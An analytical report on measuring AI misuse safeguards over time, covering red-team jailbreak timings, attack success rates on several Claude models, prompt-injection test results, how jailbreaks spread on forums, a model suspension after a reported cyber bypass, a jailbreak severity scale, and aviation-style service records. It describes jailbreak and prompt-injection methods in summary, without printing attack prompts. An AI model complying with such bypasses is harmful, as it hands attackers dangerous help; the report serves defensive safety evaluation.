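In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies said that for a single model, the team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in guarding against a narrow set of requests. This focus helps explain why a model can look robust in its developer's report while people on social media quickly get it to produce toxic text.

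Robustness also differs between companies. Davies's team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some of the latest models and about five hours for others. A deployment history also has to record what the attackers were trying to get, because two years of failed attempts to get help with biological weapons are very weak evidence of how the same product handles requests for help with fraud.

AISI used data from a public competition, in which people attacked AI agents, to check whether more capable models resist attack better even without extra protection. A model's score on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into their defences. The competition data did not measure that effort, so the conclusion rests largely on AISI's experience of working with the companies. The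 gap between five hours and ten minutes is better evidence, because the model was equally capable in both tests.

### Newer results from 2026

UK AISI said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it aimed to publish regular editions. Its list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, showed no second edition by late October 2026. The newer results concern cyberattacks and come from OpenAI's system cards, its reports on new models.

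In April 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the final setup worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds before its release in July. It found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and some worked on long tasks such as developing attacks on software. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. In July the testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. A real attacker would have none of this information, so the speed at which testers found jailbreaks does not show that safeguards had stopped improving since April.

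The repeated rounds are more informative than the times. If the safeguards had only a few weaknesses, the testers should have begun to run out of new ones to find. They did not, which fits the worry that the number of weaknesses is practically unlimited, although a few rounds are only limited evidence.

OpenAI and AISI had worked in the same way on biological safeguards from May to August 2025, with AISI attacking prototypes and OpenAI strengthening them before the next round. This is a good way to improve a safeguard, but it makes the attack effort hard to interpret, because no single version withstood the total hours of attack from all the rounds.

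### Three Claude models under the same attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much robustness can change in one release. Franco used non-refusing open-weight models to attack three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, fraud and child safety. Franco counted an attack as successful if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

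Each of the three models faced 15,652 attacks across two methods. In adaptive attacks, the request was revised in response to the model's answers, while one-shot attacks consisted of a single attempt.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 902 | 426 | 1,282 |
| Success rate, both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive method | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot method | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
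| Attacks that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive method, answered attacks only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot method, answered attacks only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 is the most robust of the three models under every scoring rule. By Franco's usual standard, attacks succeeded half as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, but three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, which more than reversed the earlier gain. If one judge's vote is enough to count an attack as successful, Fable 5.1 lost about 90% of the gain and Opus 4.8 remains the weakest. If all five judges must agree, attacks succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 4.8.

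Part of Fable 5's advantage came from answering less often. It gave no answer to 44% of the attacks, and among those it did answer, the adaptive method worked almost as well as it had against Opus 4.8. This comparison is rough because the models answered different sets of requests. If a model does well mainly because it declines so much, its developer may remove that protection by making the next version more helpful. In the one-shot results, Fable 5.1 did far worse even among answered attacks, which declining less often doesn't explain.

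Franco also used a newer model to attack Fable 5.1 than to attack the other two, so some of the apparent decline may be due to a better attacker. Franco argues that a better attacker should have done better on all the tests, whereas the one-shot rate rose 18-fold, the adaptive rate rose less than twofold, and attacks on child safety became less successful. This is good evidence that Fable 5.1 is weaker against one-shot attacks, but a newer attacker could be especially good at writing a single convincing request. Franco considers the direction of the change better established than its size.

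The judging method also affected the results. An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges and reported that the strongest attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests. With five judges and the stricter rule, this fell to 8.5%, and total confirmed successes fell from 1,620 to 1,315. A reader who missed the rule change might think that Anthropic had fixed the model.

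Franco also tried older methods that don't adapt to the target. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, they succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5. These methods made up 70% of all the attempts on Opus 4.8, so pooling every attempt gives a success rate of only 2%.

### Why a good record may not pass to the next version

The averages don't show that some categories improved while others worsened. Attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8, but only 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic introduced new cybersecurity classifiers with Fable 5, which may be why most of the improvement lasted. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of adaptive attacks on child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, but the one-shot method's success rate on criminal and economic requests rose from 0.5% to 15.7%.

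Franco concluded that operators should assess each version separately in each category rather than rely on the previous version's results. The interval between versions can be short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, eleven weeks after the first version of Franco's study.

One reason to repeat outside tests is that developers have to rebuild some classifiers for each model, as Anthropic does with its probes. In its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports doing the same with classifiers of this kind. Months of attacks on the GPT-5.6 version provide evidence about the design and training method, but nobody will have attacked the Astra version before testers begin.

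Developers also change how readily a model refuses. OpenAI's tests of the models without their other safeguards show a possible trade-off. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of harmless biology requests that the model did not refuse rose from 91.7% to 98.9%, while the share of safe responses to the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. Astra then raised the safe share to 99.8%, with slightly more unnecessary refusals. The drop with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a new model is not always as safe as the last on this measure.

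OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a larger gain against jailbreaks. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retested the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, an easier test than the new round of red-teaming it began with its latest automated attackers.

Attackers' knowledge may carry over from one version to the next more than the safeguard itself does. OpenAI says that many of its outside red-teamers build up knowledge and techniques across models. Other attackers can presumably do the same, though with less access.

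### Prompt injection after release

Prompt injection is a related problem in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) plotted the attack success rates that developers had reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates fell slightly over time, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

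The success rate depends heavily on the number of tries allowed. If tries were independent and equally likely to work, a 50% success rate within ten tries would mean a 6.7% rate per try, and a developer could report either figure for the same model.

Later results from OpenAI look much better. It tested "dots", agents powered by GPT-6 Astra that work continuously and handle email, against 16,600 malicious emails, and none succeeded. An automated attacker then refined its emails in response to the agent's behaviour, and none of its 2,638 attempts worked. These attempts formed 100 chains in which each email built on the previous one, so counting them as 100 trials is safer. The 3/T rule then gives a 95% upper bound of 3% on the chance of success per chain.

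OpenAI's results can't simply extend the earlier series, because it tested a different product with its own attacker and definition of success. The automated tests alone would have given too favourable a picture, since human testers also found problems with how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the agents' rules and retested some of those cases, but it was still working on known vulnerabilities at launch.

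The series in the *International AI Safety Report* is also limited because each result dates from shortly after the model's release. If attackers gradually learn how to defeat a safeguard, these tests won't show its decline in robustness. The results could improve with every new model even if each model became much less robust in the months after its release.

### A test that holds the safeguard fixed

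Davies called the time needed to attack a model a "pretty rough metric". He also said that whenever defenders had made progress, his team had developed more sophisticated attacks. If testers improve, a safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat this year may be stronger than one that took seven hours last year. New models and new safeguards also usually arrive together, so the published times can't show how much each contributed to a change, or whether the old safeguard became easier to defeat while it was in use.

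Developers could measure how a safeguard's robustness changes over time by keeping an old system unchanged and having new people attack it later. Suppose testers need seven hours to defeat a system in January. In July, a new group with access to everything published since then needs two hours to defeat a frozen copy of that system and ten hours to defeat its replacement. Testing only the current system each time would show a modest rise from seven hours to ten. Testing the frozen copy as well would show that the time needed to defeat the old system had fallen by over two-thirds in six months, and that the replacement took the same attackers five times as long to defeat.

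Another group could use July's tools without knowing anything published about the system since January. If this group also needed only two hours, better tools would explain the decline. If it needed seven, the decline would be due to attackers' familiarity with the system. Testing a copy that had received the usual repairs would show how much maintenance helped.

Such an experiment needn't be very large. With ten testers in each group, all of whom eventually succeed, the 95% interval for the ratio of two groups' average times to success would extend a factor of about 2.5 either way, assuming a constant success rate. If each tester took seven hours, a group would use about 70 hours of expert time, compared with the 1,736 hours Anthropic's red-teamers spent on one version of its classifiers. The developer would have to keep the old system running in private and recruit testers who had not attacked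 it before.

Automated attackers would make it even easier to repeat tests, since researchers can save them and run the same attacker against every new model. Running Franco's newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the decline in Fable 5.1 came from the change of attacker. However, Anthropic added a classifier when it returned Fable 5 to service in mid-2026, so the current version may differ from the one Franco tested.

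## How attacks spread after release, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Outside testers mostly examine a model around its release. What happens after that depends on how quickly a working bypass spreads and whether the developer learns of it before other people do. Researchers have tracked jailbreaks on online forums since ChatGPT's first months. In June 2026, a single reported bypass led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a leading model, for 19 days.

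### How jailbreaks circulated in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts. Almost four-fifths of those accounts posted only one, but 28 kept refining their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest account posted 36 in 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

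Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 families, which they called communities. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine members. On average, these small families came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days, while the larger ones came from 24 accounts and circulated for 208 days. Part of the difference in duration arises because the more prompts a family has, the further apart its earliest and latest are likely to be. The researchers suggested that people share and modify jailbreaks that work and soon drop those that don't. If so, most bypasses disappear without any action by the developer, but a few last for more than half a year.

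Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites about 23 days later. One family that started on Discord, where people need an invitation to join a server, took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The Discord users had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. A developer searching only public sites would have missed it for three and a half months.

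OpenAI's repairs had a clear effect. On the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time. But lightly rewording the most effective ones raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. Safeguards have improved a great deal since 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used dated jailbreaks from the same year to measure how fast a filter goes out of date. For one part of the data, the researchers sampled each day's jailbreaks in proportion to their user votes on a sharing website, so the mixture changed as prompts gained and lost popularity. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. The decline came only from changes in what people were sharing and asking, not from anyone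 studying the detector to get around it, so an adaptive attacker would probably have done more damage.

Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests. This worked because the popular jailbreaks changed gradually. The detector may label a completely new kind of jailbreak harmless and then be retrained on that mistake. To address this, Piet and colleagues added a separate monitor that checks whether a suspicious prompt also works as a jailbreak for other harmful requests. The monitor missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector, but it caught some new kinds that the detector had let through.

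### Who uses them now

Interest has grown since then. Reddit's main forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks had 13,500 members in Shen and colleagues' data and about 141,000 by 2025, according to *Dark LLMs* (2025). Membership is a poor measure of attack effort because many members probably never attempt a jailbreak, but people who only read the forum still learn which methods work.

Criminals seem to use jailbreaks less than these numbers suggest. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Most of the AI users there relied on ordinary commercial products. The researchers concluded that jailbroken models matter less as hacking instructors than others had claimed, partly because newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. Low-skilled users got more out of ready-made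 scripts than out of AI coding tools. The study also found encouraging evidence that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm.

Hughes and colleagues add that the criminal underground adapts exploits produced by academics, security companies and governments, and rarely invents new kinds. If the same is true of jailbreaks, a method published by researchers may weaken a safeguard more than anything criminals discover themselves.

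Some people avoid safeguards by using uncensored models, which answer requests that other models refuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three underground forums for the names of such models and, after checking the matches, found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted finished applications, and in the others skilled users explained how to build one at home instead of paying. The search would have missed sellers who don't name the model they use, so 32 is a minimum.

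These substitutes make a quiet period harder to interpret. Criminals may be leaving a safeguard alone because an unprotected model is good enough. They would have a reason to attack it if the protected model became much more capable than the alternatives.

Forum posts are also weak evidence of what people do in private accounts. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers had used its coding tool to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. By September 2026, according to *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), it was reporting similar campaigns by criminal groups and hacktivists. This doesn't contradict the forum study, which came out six months earlier and excluded states and serious organised crime.

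### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anyone who bypassed all of Fable's cyber safeguards would therefore have gained access to much the same abilities that Anthropic was keeping from the public.

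According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AISI and private organisations had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's model card as reporting that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic evidently did not count this jailbreak as universal, so its claim again depends on how the term is defined.

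Researchers at Amazon then found a bypass that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the issue with US officials, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. CNAS writes that the order followed Anthropic's failure to fix the jailbreak and disable access immediately, and that the government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model before.

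The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. CNAS reports that the administration described the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, explains why officials might have taken the finding seriously. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so Fable 5 might pose the same danger if people could easily get past them.

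Anthropic called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new model releases. Its main evidence was a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

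Katie Moussouris, a security expert, also thought the government had overreacted. She had read the report at Anthropic's request and said the company was not paying her. In remarks quoted by Willison, she said the model had done ordinary defensive work and that removing this ability would make it worse at fixing bugs.

The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else they could have obtained. A bypass that works only for easy vulnerabilities and one that also works for hard ones could both expose vulnerabilities that any model can find. To tell the two apart, testers would have to try the same technique on vulnerabilities that only the strongest models can find.

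Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-class models. It also reports that the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government's decision to lift the controls suggests it accepted at least part of this argument, although by then Anthropic had also developed a new classifier and promised the government earlier access to future models and safeguards.

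Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic sets its filters. It has them block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic classes a jailbreak as minor if it unlocks only requests within the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

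A wider margin should let fewer dangerous requests through, but it also blocks more harmless ones, which people may then try to get past the filter. A developer who widens the margin could therefore record more bypasses even as the product becomes safer. For this reason, a deployment history needs to include what each bypass unlocked.

### A severity score that changes with time

Anthropic began drafting a common scale for such cases with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

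| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The user needs great skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
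| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick repair, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and getting the model to reproduce a textbook example of a common attack is CJS-0.

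Anthropic also gives an example based on Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have received a high rating. The same behaviour today would be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is therefore zero.

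Discoverability can push the rating the other way. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher reports in confidence scores zero on that axis, but it gets the full score if someone posts it online a month later, again without any change in the model. So a severity rating in a deployment history needs a date, and the developer has to redo it when a technique leaks or other tools catch up. The zero for a confidential report assumes that nobody else has found the same technique, which the developer usually can't know.

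By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass provided no capability gain, so under the rule it would be CJS-0 however many people learned of it. The rating therefore depends heavily on one judgement, and the company whose product is at issue may be the one making it. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce and assess reported jailbreaks. It proposes four axes of its own, three of which roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and agent tasks. Techzine, a technology news site, doubted that Anthropic's criteria would be widely adopted and noted that OpenAI was missing from the list of partners.

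### What blocking one technique shows

Anthropic did not say how many attempts its figure of over 99% was based on. By the 3/T rule, even a test in which nothing got through would need about 300 attempts to support such a figure with 95% confidence. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts with one technique are unlikely to be independent, though, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

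The result is good evidence that Anthropic repaired the reported weakness. It is also evidence that the company can build and release a repair within three weeks while negotiating with a government, although its rapid-response cycle is meant to take days. It is much weaker evidence of how the safeguard will perform against the next technique, because attackers who know that this one is blocked will try something else. Even a close variant may get through, as reworded jailbreaks did in 2023.

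The new classifier may also stop some other techniques, since it blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did. This extra protection may last only until Anthropic reduces those false alarms, as it plans to do.

By the time Fable 5 was due to return, Techzine had described the technique to its readers, which would give the technique the full score for discoverability. This publicity weakens the repair, because people who can no longer use the technique have still learned what kind of request was hard for the safeguards to classify.

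Testers spent thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, yet someone found a narrow bypass within days of release. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of jailbreak. The number of attackers also changed after release. Suppose testers had spent 5,000 hours, and one in 10,000 of 100 million users then spent an hour trying to get past the safeguards. That would be 10,000 hours, twice the testers' total, and the forecast T/(T + x) would give the safeguards only a 33% chance of lasting those hours without a universal jailbreak.

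When Fable returned, Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks and was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it confirmed the severity.

### Misuse that came to light later

Anthropic also requires 30-day retention of Fable customers' data so that it can study jailbreaks and look for successful attacks. It can't search any data it later deletes for earlier uses of a newly discovered bypass.

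Since June, Anthropic has also looked for misuse by having the model write a short assessment of the conversation after each answer, including how urgently a person should review it. Zhang and colleagues report that on Fable 5 these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. They also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

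Anyone who judged Fable's record without this monitoring would therefore have thought it better than it was. The misuse may not have involved a bypass, since the safeguards allow some requests that break Anthropic's usage policy. The 78% also leaves out conversations that both methods missed, so it isn't the detection rate for all misuse. And someone who misled the model into answering may also have misled it about how harmful the conversation was.

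Even a 1% false-positive rate creates a lot of work for reviewers. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about 13 of every 14 flags would be false alarms. They would have to rely heavily on the priority scores, and misuse with a low score could go unread for a long time.

### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Amodei separately delayed training of the next model until January and said no security incident had prompted that delay. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic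 CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety-related projects.

By then Anthropic had used its classifiers in products for 18 months, but it still did not consider its protection against misuse good enough for the next models. One likely reason is that bypassing the safeguards of a more capable model can do more harm, so robustness that was adequate for one model may not be enough for its successor.

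The pause also limits the evidence, because the public can't attack a model's safeguards while Anthropic withholds it. The decision to release the model will have to depend on the hours testers spend on it and on what happened to earlier models.

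## How developers record a safeguard's history

Engineers in aviation and industrial safety have long had rules for reusing software based on its past record. The rules assume that nobody is trying to make the software fail. They are still a good starting point for recording an AI safeguard's history, because guidance for AI developers is much less specific about what to record.

### Service history in aviation and industry

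DO-178 is the main standard for aircraft software. A company normally complies by showing that it followed a strict development process, with dozens of objectives for the most critical software. If it can't show this, perhaps because the software came from another industry, it can base part of its case on "product service history", a continuous period in which people used the software in a known environment and recorded its failures. The period must be continuous so that the company can't leave out times when the software misbehaved or sat idle. The current version of the standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*.

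*Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002) turns an earlier version of these rules into 88 questions for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Just over half are about problem reports. An assessor asks, for example, whether each report names the software version, and whether the maker logs a problem once or every time it occurs. Reports are often incomplete because users who find a way around a problem stop reporting it. If some customers install a patch and others don't, their hours of use belong to different versions, and the assessor can count only the hours from versions similar to the one the company wants to use.

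The earlier use must also resemble the new one. If only ten of 10,000 copies in service run under similar conditions, only those ten count. Ferrell and Ferrell give two examples of systems that failed when conditions changed. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself after an error in a function carried over from Ariane 4, even though the new launch sequence no longer needed that function. The Patriot missile system's designers expected it to run for hours at a time against aircraft. When soldiers ran it for days against missiles, its clock drifted and it failed to intercept one.

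Assessors also need a sensible unit of time. Flight hours would be misleading for software that runs only during landing, so counting landings makes more sense.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety equipment, has a similar route called "proven in use". Assessors commonly look for at least 100 installed units and 1 million to 100 million or more operating hours, according to Cristal Standards (2026). The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or close enough, according to Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software*. If they differ at all, the company must do additional analysis and testing.

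Even without attackers, these conditions are hard to meet. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/T rule, showing this from service history alone would take three billion failure-free hours. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) reported that certification projects were not using software service history at all, and were using the hardware equivalent only where a failure would have minor effects.

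### What an attacker changes

The requirement for a single version is difficult to meet because developers change AI safeguards in response to attacks. The older aviation standard doesn't specify when a change should reset the count of service time. Under a related standard for air traffic systems, a failure can invalidate all the service time before its repair. A developer that retrained a classifier every day and reset the count each time would never have more than a day's history. Resetting it is too strict if the design and most of the training data stay the same, but counting every hour since the first release is too generous.

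In the aviation guidance, Mutuel and colleagues explain that a history may remain valid after a safety problem if the maker shows that the problem was an isolated mistake, but not if the development process is likely to have produced others like it. For an AI safeguard, three bypasses that exploit the same weakness would be a reason to discount the earlier hours of deployment, even if the developer has blocked all three.

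When a safeguard faces attackers, a comparison of its past and future use has to cover who is attacking, what they want and which tools they have. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor objects that software can contain a fatal fault that its surroundings never trigger, so it could run for a thousand years without revealing the fault. An attacker searches for the trigger, so it is only weak evidence of robustness that ordinary requests stay the same from year to year.

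Unlike pilots, attackers have reasons to keep problems secret. Better reporting forms won't fix this, so the developer has to test its own monitoring.

Operating hours are nearly worthless as evidence of a safeguard's robustness, because they accumulate even when nobody attacks it. A thousand servers running the same classifier would reach a million hours in six weeks. The useful count is the number of serious attempts to defeat the safeguard, just as the useful count for landing software is the number of attempted landings.

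### What AI guidance recommends

The U.S. AI Safety Institute comes closest to treating earlier deployment as evidence. In January 2025 it issued for comment a second draft of its voluntary guideline, which introduces "proxy models", models already in use that probably have similar abilities to the planned model. The institute recommends collecting evidence on how often people misuse proxy models and how well their safeguards work, giving priority to widely used and studied models. It advises developers to be less certain of this evidence the more the planned model differs from the proxy. It also advises them to establish that a safeguard works before relying on it, for example by red-teaming it and by monitoring how safeguards perform on proxy models.

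The same draft also accounts for attackers learning over time. It recommends that developers consider what may become public about how to get around a safeguard, whether they will hear of it before the public does, and whether they could fix the weakness quickly. So the institute recognises both readings of a deployment history, but it gives no method for combining them.

Its documentation lists cover much of what belongs in a safeguard's history. For each red-team exercise, the developer would record the goal and the testers' expertise, resources, level of access and available time. The developer would also compare its past risk predictions with what happened to proxy models. Such a comparison could check claims like Anthropic's 2025 prediction about how often a highly effective public jailbreak would exist.

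However, these lists are organized by model. If one filter has protected four models in turn, its history could be scattered across four sets of documents, and nobody may add up the hours or notice that the same weakness keeps returning.

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a more general procedure in five steps and comes with a short template of questions for developers. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards and gathers evidence that they work. It also plans regular reassessments, partly because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate at release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

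The institute's summary gives red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks as examples of evidence. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention earlier deployment. A developer could follow all five steps for each new model without including what it learned about the same safeguard on the previous model.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers only the most advanced models, warns that information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often scattered, and that companies may have lost or overwritten it by the time they learn of the incident. Signatories therefore need to keep track of relevant information beforehand. For a safeguard, this would include failed attacks and small bypasses that seemed unimportant at the time.

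Signatories must also carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but needn't repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". This saves pointless work, but a signatory could mistakenly reuse a year-old red-team result because the classifier hasn't changed, even though attackers now know much more about it.

When signatories update their overall safety framework, they must add a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the change. A similar log for each classifier would meet much of the aviation requirement for version control.

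### What developers disclose

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models, and nine cover the timing or frequency of evaluations, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same companies on 65 criteria adapted largely from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%.

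The scores measure written commitments, so a company could keep better records than it commits to in its framework. They also cover much more than safeguards. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker between versions without a clear explanation, and a dated log would show this kind of change.

Anthropic's framework also shows how a company can tie retesting to the wrong kind of change. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes the framework as requiring full capability testing after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of fine-tuning. Both triggers track how much the model has improved, so attackers could learn more about a safeguard on an unchanged model without triggering a retest. Anthropic covered part of this gap elsewhere by promising to investigate if low-effort jailbreaks began to circulate.

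Developers' reports on individual systems contain more of the numbers. For successive versions of its classifiers, Anthropic has published how many attempts red-teamers made and how many serious bypasses they found. For some versions, it has also published the hours spent attacking and the share of ordinary traffic refused. OpenAI's system cards have included AISI's jailbreak results. Most of these figures cover a short period around a release, so readers have to piece together a safeguard's history from documents that use different definitions.

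A safeguard's history after release is harder to follow. For example, Anthropic did not say how many attempts its test of the repair to Claude Fable 5 included, and it had put less emphasis on the monitoring work that could have produced a detection rate.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to document their safeguard assessments in a structured form, borrowing from the safety cases that other industries use.

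### A record for the old filter

Skilled attackers had spent 3,000 hours on the old filter from the first section and bypassed it three times in the first 300 hours. Suppose its developer had kept a full record, and had retrained the filter and moved it to a new model in June 2026. The table shows what the record might contain in December. Fields marked "Aviation" or "AI guidance" are adapted from the rules and recommendations above. Fields marked "Synthesis" don't appear in this form in any of those sources, but are included because earlier cases showed a need for them.

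| Field | Entry for the old filter | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and dates | 1.0 from December 2024; 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 after repairs, the last in March 2025; 2.0 from June 2026 | Aviation |
| Models protected | Model A until June 2026, then Model B, which can also run code | Aviation, AI guidance |
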